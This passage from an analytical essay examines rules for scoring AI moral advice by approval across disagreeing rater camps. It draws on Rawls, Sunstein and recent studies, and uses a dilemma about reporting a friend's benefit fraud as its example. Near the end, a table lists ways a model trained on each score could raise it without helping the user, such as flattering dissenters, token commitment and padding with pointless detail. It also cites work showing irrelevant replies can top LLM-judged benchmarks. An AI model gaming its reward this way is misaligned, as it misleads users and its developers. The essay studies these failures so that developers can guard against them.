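Miller and colleagues don't measure whether AI notes have become more alike or less specific, so Li and colleagues' warning remains untested. The benefits of AI notes are easier to see, because 42% of the posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI systems, and readers of those posts would otherwise probably have seen no correction.

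### The case for thin agreement

A text that leaves out people's deepest disagreements isn't necessarily a failure. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the political philosopher John Rawls argued that a society whose citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views can be both just and stable through an overlapping consensus, in which citizens support the same principles of justice for reasons that come from their own outlooks. For example, a believer might support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because the state shouldn't judge beliefs.

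Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. People in an overlapping consensus would keep to the shared principles even if their own side became dominant, because they accept those principles on moral grounds. He therefore saw agreement from different starting points as an achievement, and the shared recommendation to the user has some of the same appeal.

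But Rawls also gives a reason to be wary of training on a bridging score. He thought a conception of justice would be "political in the wrong way" if someone tailored it to win over the views people already held. He wanted to work out the principles first and then ask whether people with different outlooks could endorse them. A developer follows that order by writing the best advice possible and then checking it with both camps, but reverses it by training a model to win their approval.

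The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a more everyday kind of thin agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that people often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on why. Some want to protect endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, and others because people benefit from it. Both groups can support the same law without resolving that dispute or giving up their convictions. Similarly, judges who disagree about the purpose of the law can agree on how to decide a case.

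Sunstein also described the opposite pattern, in which people agree on an abstract principle, such as free speech, but not on what it requires in practice. The vague reply fits this pattern, because both camps favour honesty and kindness but disagree about whether an honest, kind person would report the friend. The shared recommendation answers the user's question about what to do next and leaves the principles open.

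Like the argument for giving each camp equal weight, this defence is stronger for people who live under the same laws than for one person seeking advice. In that second case, the raters' agreement matters mainly as a sign that the advice is good.

### When the user has to choose tonight

The obvious objection to this defence is that the user needs to know what to do, even if other people cannot agree about it. The strength of this objection depends on her situation.

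If the user has no deadline, the shared recommendation serves her well, because she can talk to her friend tonight and still decide to report the friend later. The missing reasons become a problem only if the friend refuses to stop. The "report" camp supported the conversation as a way to end the fraud, so they would now tell the user to report her friend, while the "don't report" camp supported it as an alternative to reporting and would say that she has done enough. A reply that omits its reasons to please both camps gives her no way to work out the next step.

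Now suppose that an investigator has phoned and will call back in the morning to ask whether the friend has a job. Talking to the friend tonight is no longer enough. Both camps might agree that the user shouldn't lie, but she still has to choose between telling the investigator what she knows and declining to answer. The camps will probably split over that choice, so any reply that makes it for her will disappoint one of them.

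A balanced reply may still help if she hasn't considered some of the arguments, but not if she has been going over them all week.

On the other hand, her need for a recommendation doesn't give an AI system good grounds for one. The trolley experiment suggests that a confident reply tonight might make the decision for her, even without good arguments. The system may also give the same recommendation to thousands of people in similar situations, and a wrong one will mislead many of them. When the system has no better grounds than the user, a careful, balanced reply may be the right one. This doesn't justify refusing or being vague, which would also leave the decision with her but give her less to base it on.

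## How can a rule reward advice that commits itself?

The simplest fix would be to add a bonus to every reply that recommends something, but this would also reward bad recommendations, and a model trained on the score would learn to recommend something even when it had no grounds to. Going by PARETO, a bonus of 0.075 points would offset the average penalty for taking a side under the camp mean. At least seven other remedies are more selective. Researchers have tried some of them on policy statements, but hardly any on personal advice.

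### Compare replies that recommend the same option

A developer can rank the "report" replies against each other, and the "don't report" replies against each other. In the model of rewards and penalties, every "report" reply gains *g* in one camp and loses *d* in the other. These terms are the same for every reply in the comparison, so they cancel out and only quality affects the order. This works even if one camp is much harsher than the other, because it is equally harsh on every reply being compared.

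The drawback is that the developer can no longer use the ranking to decide which option to recommend. The developer gets the best case for reporting the friend and the best case against, and has to choose between them on other grounds.

Someone also has to sort the replies into groups. "Speak to her, and report her if she carries on" could go in the "report" group or in one of its own. Park and colleagues used replies that paired each of two decisions with each of two sets of reasons, and checked their sorting with annotators who couldn't see the intended labels. They required annotators to identify both the recommendation and the value behind it at least 85% of the time, and to do about equally well whether or not they shared that value.

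### Ask the people who disagree

Another remedy is to score a reply only by its approval among raters who reject its recommendation. If a reply recommends reporting, for example, only the ratings from people who oppose reporting count, and vice versa.

A committed reply gets the same score as under the max-min rule, because the camp that likes it least is normally the one that rejects its recommendation. But balanced and evasive replies no longer get a score and can't win, because they make no recommendation for a camp to reject. A developer who wants to keep useful balanced replies has to judge them separately.

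Like the max-min rule, this remedy favours the verdict of the less tolerant group, so its scores are safer for comparing two "report" replies than for comparing a "report" reply with a "don't report" one.

PARETO contains ratings of this kind, although Stray and colleagues did not use them to select answers. However, the remedy depends on how much better dissenters would rate an answer that treated their view fairly but still rejected it. Nobody knows this, because PARETO's one-sided answers were written as advocacy.

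### Rate the reasons separately

A rater who dislikes a recommendation may still respect the argument for it. Asking for separate scores lets the rater record disagreement with the recommendation without lowering the argument's score.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a simulation that divides feedback in a similar way. Language models play lawmakers, and each lawmaker comments on a draft compromise under four headings: what the draft gets right about the lawmaker's position, what it leaves out, what it distorts, and a one-sentence verdict. Only the verdict sets the rating, while the other comments guide the next revision.

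For moral advice, a developer could do the opposite and score the first three headings but ignore the verdict. Whichever side is right, a dissenter could usefully point out that a "report" reply states the case for loyalty fairly but doesn't mention that the friend could lose her flat.

People may not keep the two judgments apart, just as they didn't separate approval from fairness in PARETO. Stray and colleagues cite research on news in which ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness and objectivity also reflected one overall impression. Questions with checkable answers may help, such as "Does the reply say what could happen to her home?" But they take longer to write and answer, and they cover only the considerations the developer thought of.

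### Score specificity apart from support

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, tested a website on which students practised writing policies that people with different views could support. A language model predicted how much each of 90 interviewees would support a draft, and the students whose policies won the most support earned a bonus. Some of the 44 students could also hear recordings of the interviewees explaining their views, while the rest saw only the predicted levels of support.

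The researchers scored the drafts for quality separately from support, using a rubric with four parts:

| Part | Range | What earns the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Validity (*V*) | 0–1 | A real policy statement, made in good faith |
| Specificity (*S*) | 0–3 | Several concrete details, such as amounts, conditions or who pays |
| Justification (*J*) | 0–2 | At least one complete link from a reason to the conclusion |
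| Perspective (*P*) | 0–1 | Some recognition of competing concerns |

Quality = *V* × (*S*/3 + *J*/2 + *P*)/3

Both groups of students finished with predicted support of about 70% to 75%, so a developer who looked only at support would have seen no difference between them. Average quality was 0.46 for those who heard the recordings and 0.35 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The clearest gap was in recognising other perspectives (0.59 against 0.31). One student who saw only the numbers described adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" to win support.

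Ravi and colleagues wrote the rubric for policies, but it is easy to apply to replies about the friend. These scores reflect one interpretation of the rubric.

| Reply | *S* | *J* | *P* | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be honest, be kind and stay true to your values." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tell her this week that you know, and urge her to stop claiming." | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| A balanced reply with no recommendation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
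| "Report her, because that money is meant for people with no other income." | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| "Report her if she is still claiming on Friday, because other people need that money, even though she may struggle with the rent." | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |

The rubric has the advantage of separating the balanced reply from the vague one. But it also ranks the balanced reply above clear advice to talk to the friend, because it averages the parts, so a point for perspective can make up for the lack of a recommendation. A developer who wants replies to commit to a recommendation could require specificity first, as the rubric does with validity, and then rank the replies that qualify by their support.

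Scoring adds work, though a model can do much of it. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed closely with two human coders, but only on the 12 statements that the coders had used to refine the rubric.

#### Testing what a reply tells people to do

A reply can sound specific without being specific. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) propose a test based on how people apply a policy, not on its wording. Raters read a policy and a concrete case, then say whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. The two answers give a number from 0 (prohibits) to 1 (permits), with 0.5 for a rater who thinks the policy does neither. If *x* is the average across raters, the policy's ambiguity for that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The policy's overall score, which they call DELTA, is the average ambiguity over all the cases.

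Suppose the advice is "Do what a good friend would do," and raters judge whether it permits the user to phone the benefit office tonight. If half think it permits the call and half think it prohibits it, *x* is 0.5 and the ambiguity is 1, the maximum. If the advice is instead "Give her until Friday before you report her," and 95% think it prohibits the call, the ambiguity is 0.19.

A refusal also scores 1, because it neither permits nor prohibits anything, and so does a reply that only sets out both sides. DELTA can therefore detect a missing recommendation but, unlike the rubric in *Agora*, can't distinguish a balanced reply from an empty one.

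Dong and colleagues also asked language models directly how ambiguous a text was. On a set of 20 policies designed to separate decisive wording from real clarity, the models ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the DELTA order. The researchers built that set to expose this weakness, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in practice. They also tested a cheaper version of DELTA that replaces the raters with simulated ones. On 20 university speech policies, its scores correlated at only 0.48 with scores from real people.

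They then used the simulated version to test whether more ambiguous statements get more support. In four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous statements got no more support from the group that liked them least. Among statements that the Habermas Machine wrote for divided groups, the more ambiguous ones drew strong agreement less often and slight agreement or neutrality more often, while disagreement hardly changed.

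This is the best evidence so far against the worry that vague statements score better. If it holds for moral advice, a developer could require specific replies without losing much support. But the results are correlations, and nobody in those Polis conversations was repeatedly revising a statement to raise its score. Students using *Agora* were doing that, and some found that obscure wording could help. Training also repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score, so the model's situation is closer to the students'.

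### Put an empty reply in the pool

Before relying on a rule, a developer can test it by including a deliberately empty reply, such as "Only you can know what feels right," among the replies it ranks. If the rule ranks this reply above well-argued advice that takes a position, the developer rejects the rule.

With the figures from the earlier comparison of four replies, the camp mean and the product rule pass this test, but the max-min rule fails. Maximum equal approval passes only if the pool also contains the balanced reply, so a developer should run the test with several pools.

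The test has a precedent in the evaluation of language models. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that giving the same irrelevant reply to every question could top benchmarks judged by language models. Empty statements also appear unintentionally. In early tests of a system for summarising opinions, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) found in *Generative Social Choice* that the model sometimes wrote that abortion was a sensitive topic that evoked strong emotions, without taking a position. They added a filter for such statements, but it found none in their main experiment.

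Committed advice that is known to be well argued is harder to get than the one extra reply. The test needs such advice because a rule that ranks advice below the empty reply is wrong only if the advice is better. The developer could ask specialists to choose the advice, or write pairs of replies in which one has a planted flaw.

### Adjust scores within each topic

Milli and colleagues suggest making bridging sensitive to topic, so that it doesn't push controversial subjects down the ranking. For advice, each dilemma can serve as its own topic. A developer would then train a model on the highest-scoring reply to each dilemma, rather than on every reply above a fixed score.

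This protects difficult questions but not committed replies to them, because an evasive reply with the highest score still comes first. The best of three bad replies also looks as good as the best of three excellent ones, so a developer would need some minimum standard that doesn't depend on approval.

### Return more than one answer

Much of the pressure to be vague comes from trying to suit everyone with one reply. An AI system could instead return several replies, each committed to a different option.

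Fish and colleagues developed a method for this, called generative social choice, to summarise public opinion. People describe their views in their own words. A language model predicts how well a new statement would capture each person's view, and writes statements for groups who think alike. With 100 people and room for five statements, the method looks for a statement that suits 20 people very well, sets those 20 aside, and repeats the search with the rest.

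The method aims for a standard called balanced justified representation, in which each statement represents an equal number of people. A set of statements fails this standard if a group large enough to deserve its own statement has an alternative that every member would rate at or above some level, while they all rate their assigned statements below that level. The researchers chose one statement to represent each person's whole view. They argue that letting people count partial agreement with several statements would produce vague, inoffensive ones.

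In a pilot on abortion policy, the method turned the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights, one was clearly against, and one expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of hardship. The researchers then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each, and 84 of them said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o simply wrote five statements from the same opinions, the figure was 78. Most of the success therefore seems to come from offering several statements, and less from the method of choosing them.

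The number of statements matters less in a later version. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) limits the total number of words and divides them in proportion to how many people hold each view. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so the majority's view gets nine-tenths of the words. In the friend's case, a 200-word answer would give 140 words to reporting and 60 to keeping quiet.

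Boehmer and colleagues tested the system on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its statements averaged 3.4 to 3.9 on a six-point scale of predicted satisfaction, against 2.5 to 3.3 for the alternatives. But GPT-4o both wrote the statements and, through a different procedure, predicted the scores, and the researchers didn't ask any users.

The method is harder to apply to advice. Fish and colleagues wanted statements that matched people's prior verdicts, so they asked how well each statement captured the person's own view. A weak argument could score well if it took the side the rater already held. A developer would still have to find the best reply for each option, perhaps by comparing only replies with the same recommendation. Someone who receives one reply that says "report her" and another that says "don't" still has to decide, though a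 committed argument for each side may help her more than a balanced summary. Giving each option space in proportion to its support also brings back the influence of whoever the developer recruited, and there is no obvious reason to shorten the argument for keeping quiet because 70 strangers rejected it.

### A test for one dilemma

Several of these remedies can work together. For the friend's case, a developer could proceed as follows.

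1. Write two "report" replies and two "don't report" replies, one of each well argued and one badly argued. Add a balanced reply and an empty one. Match them for length and tone, and check that readers can identify each recommendation.
2. Ask raters whether the user should report her friend, before they read anything, and include an "undecided" option.
3. Stratify the raters by verdict, so that both camps are large enough, and assign the replies at random within each camp.
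4. Ask for approval of the whole reply and, separately, for a rating of its reasons.
5. Apply the rule to the empty reply first. If the rule passes, compare the replies within each recommendation, and only then compare the winners.

The table gives invented results for approval.

| Reply | "Report" camp | "Don't report" camp | Camp mean | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Report", well argued | 85% | 50% | 67.5 | 50 |
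| "Report", badly argued | 80% | 30% | 55 | 30 |
| "Don't report", well argued | 45% | 85% | 65 | 45 |
| "Don't report", badly argued | 25% | 80% | 52.5 | 25 |
| Balanced | 65% | 65% | 65 | none |
| Empty | 55% | 60% | 57.5 | none |

The camp mean passes the test because both well-argued replies beat the empty one, while the max-min rule would fail it. When two replies make the same recommendation, dissenters rate the better-argued one 20 points higher. That leaves three good replies, with camp means of 67.5, 65 and 65. Even with 385 raters from each camp for every reply, gaps of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. The developer now knows which arguments are worth sending but still doesn't know whether the user should report her friend.

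#### How many raters?

Suppose 50% of dissenters would approve of one "report" reply and 60% would approve of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

dissenting raters for each reply.

If only 10% of people reject the recommendation, a developer who recruits without regard to verdict needs about 3,850 people per reply. At a 70–30 split, a "report" reply needs about 1,280. With stratified recruitment, the developer may still have to ask 3,850 people for their verdict in the 10% case, but only the 385 dissenters have to read and rate the reply.

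PARETO had only about nine people from each camp rate each answer, but its graded scale makes each rating more informative than a yes or no. If scores typically differ from their average by 0.3, about 140 dissenters per reply could be enough to detect a difference of 0.10, which is still 15 times as many as PARETO had. Even fewer would be needed if the same dissenters rated both replies, although reading one reply may change how they judge the next.

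### Passing the test without giving good advice

A model trained on any of these scores may learn to raise the score in ways that don't help the user. Developers can also fool themselves by choosing a test that their preferred rule will pass.

| Remedy | How to satisfy it without good advice |
|---|---|
| Compare the same recommendation | Add warmth and polish, which both camps reward |
| Ask dissenters | Flatter them: "Only a truly loyal friend would hesitate. Report her." |
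| Rate the reasons | Give the other side's best reasons at length, then recommend the opposite without explaining why |
| Score specificity | Add pointless details: "Report her online at 9 a.m. on Tuesday." |
| Include an empty reply | Choose a cold refusal that almost anything would beat |
| Adjust within topics | Compare a mediocre reply with worse ones |
| Return several replies | Write one strong reply and a feeble one for the other side |

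Several remedies are vulnerable to token commitment. "On balance you should probably report her, though not reporting her would be just as reasonable" contains a recommendation, so it enters the "report" group and is scored by raters who oppose reporting. They have little reason to mark it down, because it presents their view as equally reasonable, so it could score higher than a reply that makes a real case for reporting.

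The justification score has a similar weakness. Ravi and colleagues measure whether a reason is present and clear, and deliberately don't judge whether it is a good one. "Report her, because friends should never keep secrets" would therefore get full marks for justification.

A reply is less able to pass on firm wording alone when raters are asked about a concrete case. For example, a developer could ask them whether the reply tells the user to phone the benefit office this week or lets her wait. If they can't agree, the reply hasn't committed to a recommendation, even if it opens firmly. But raters could also agree on what a reply recommends when the advice is terrible, so this check can establish only that the reply makes a recommendation.
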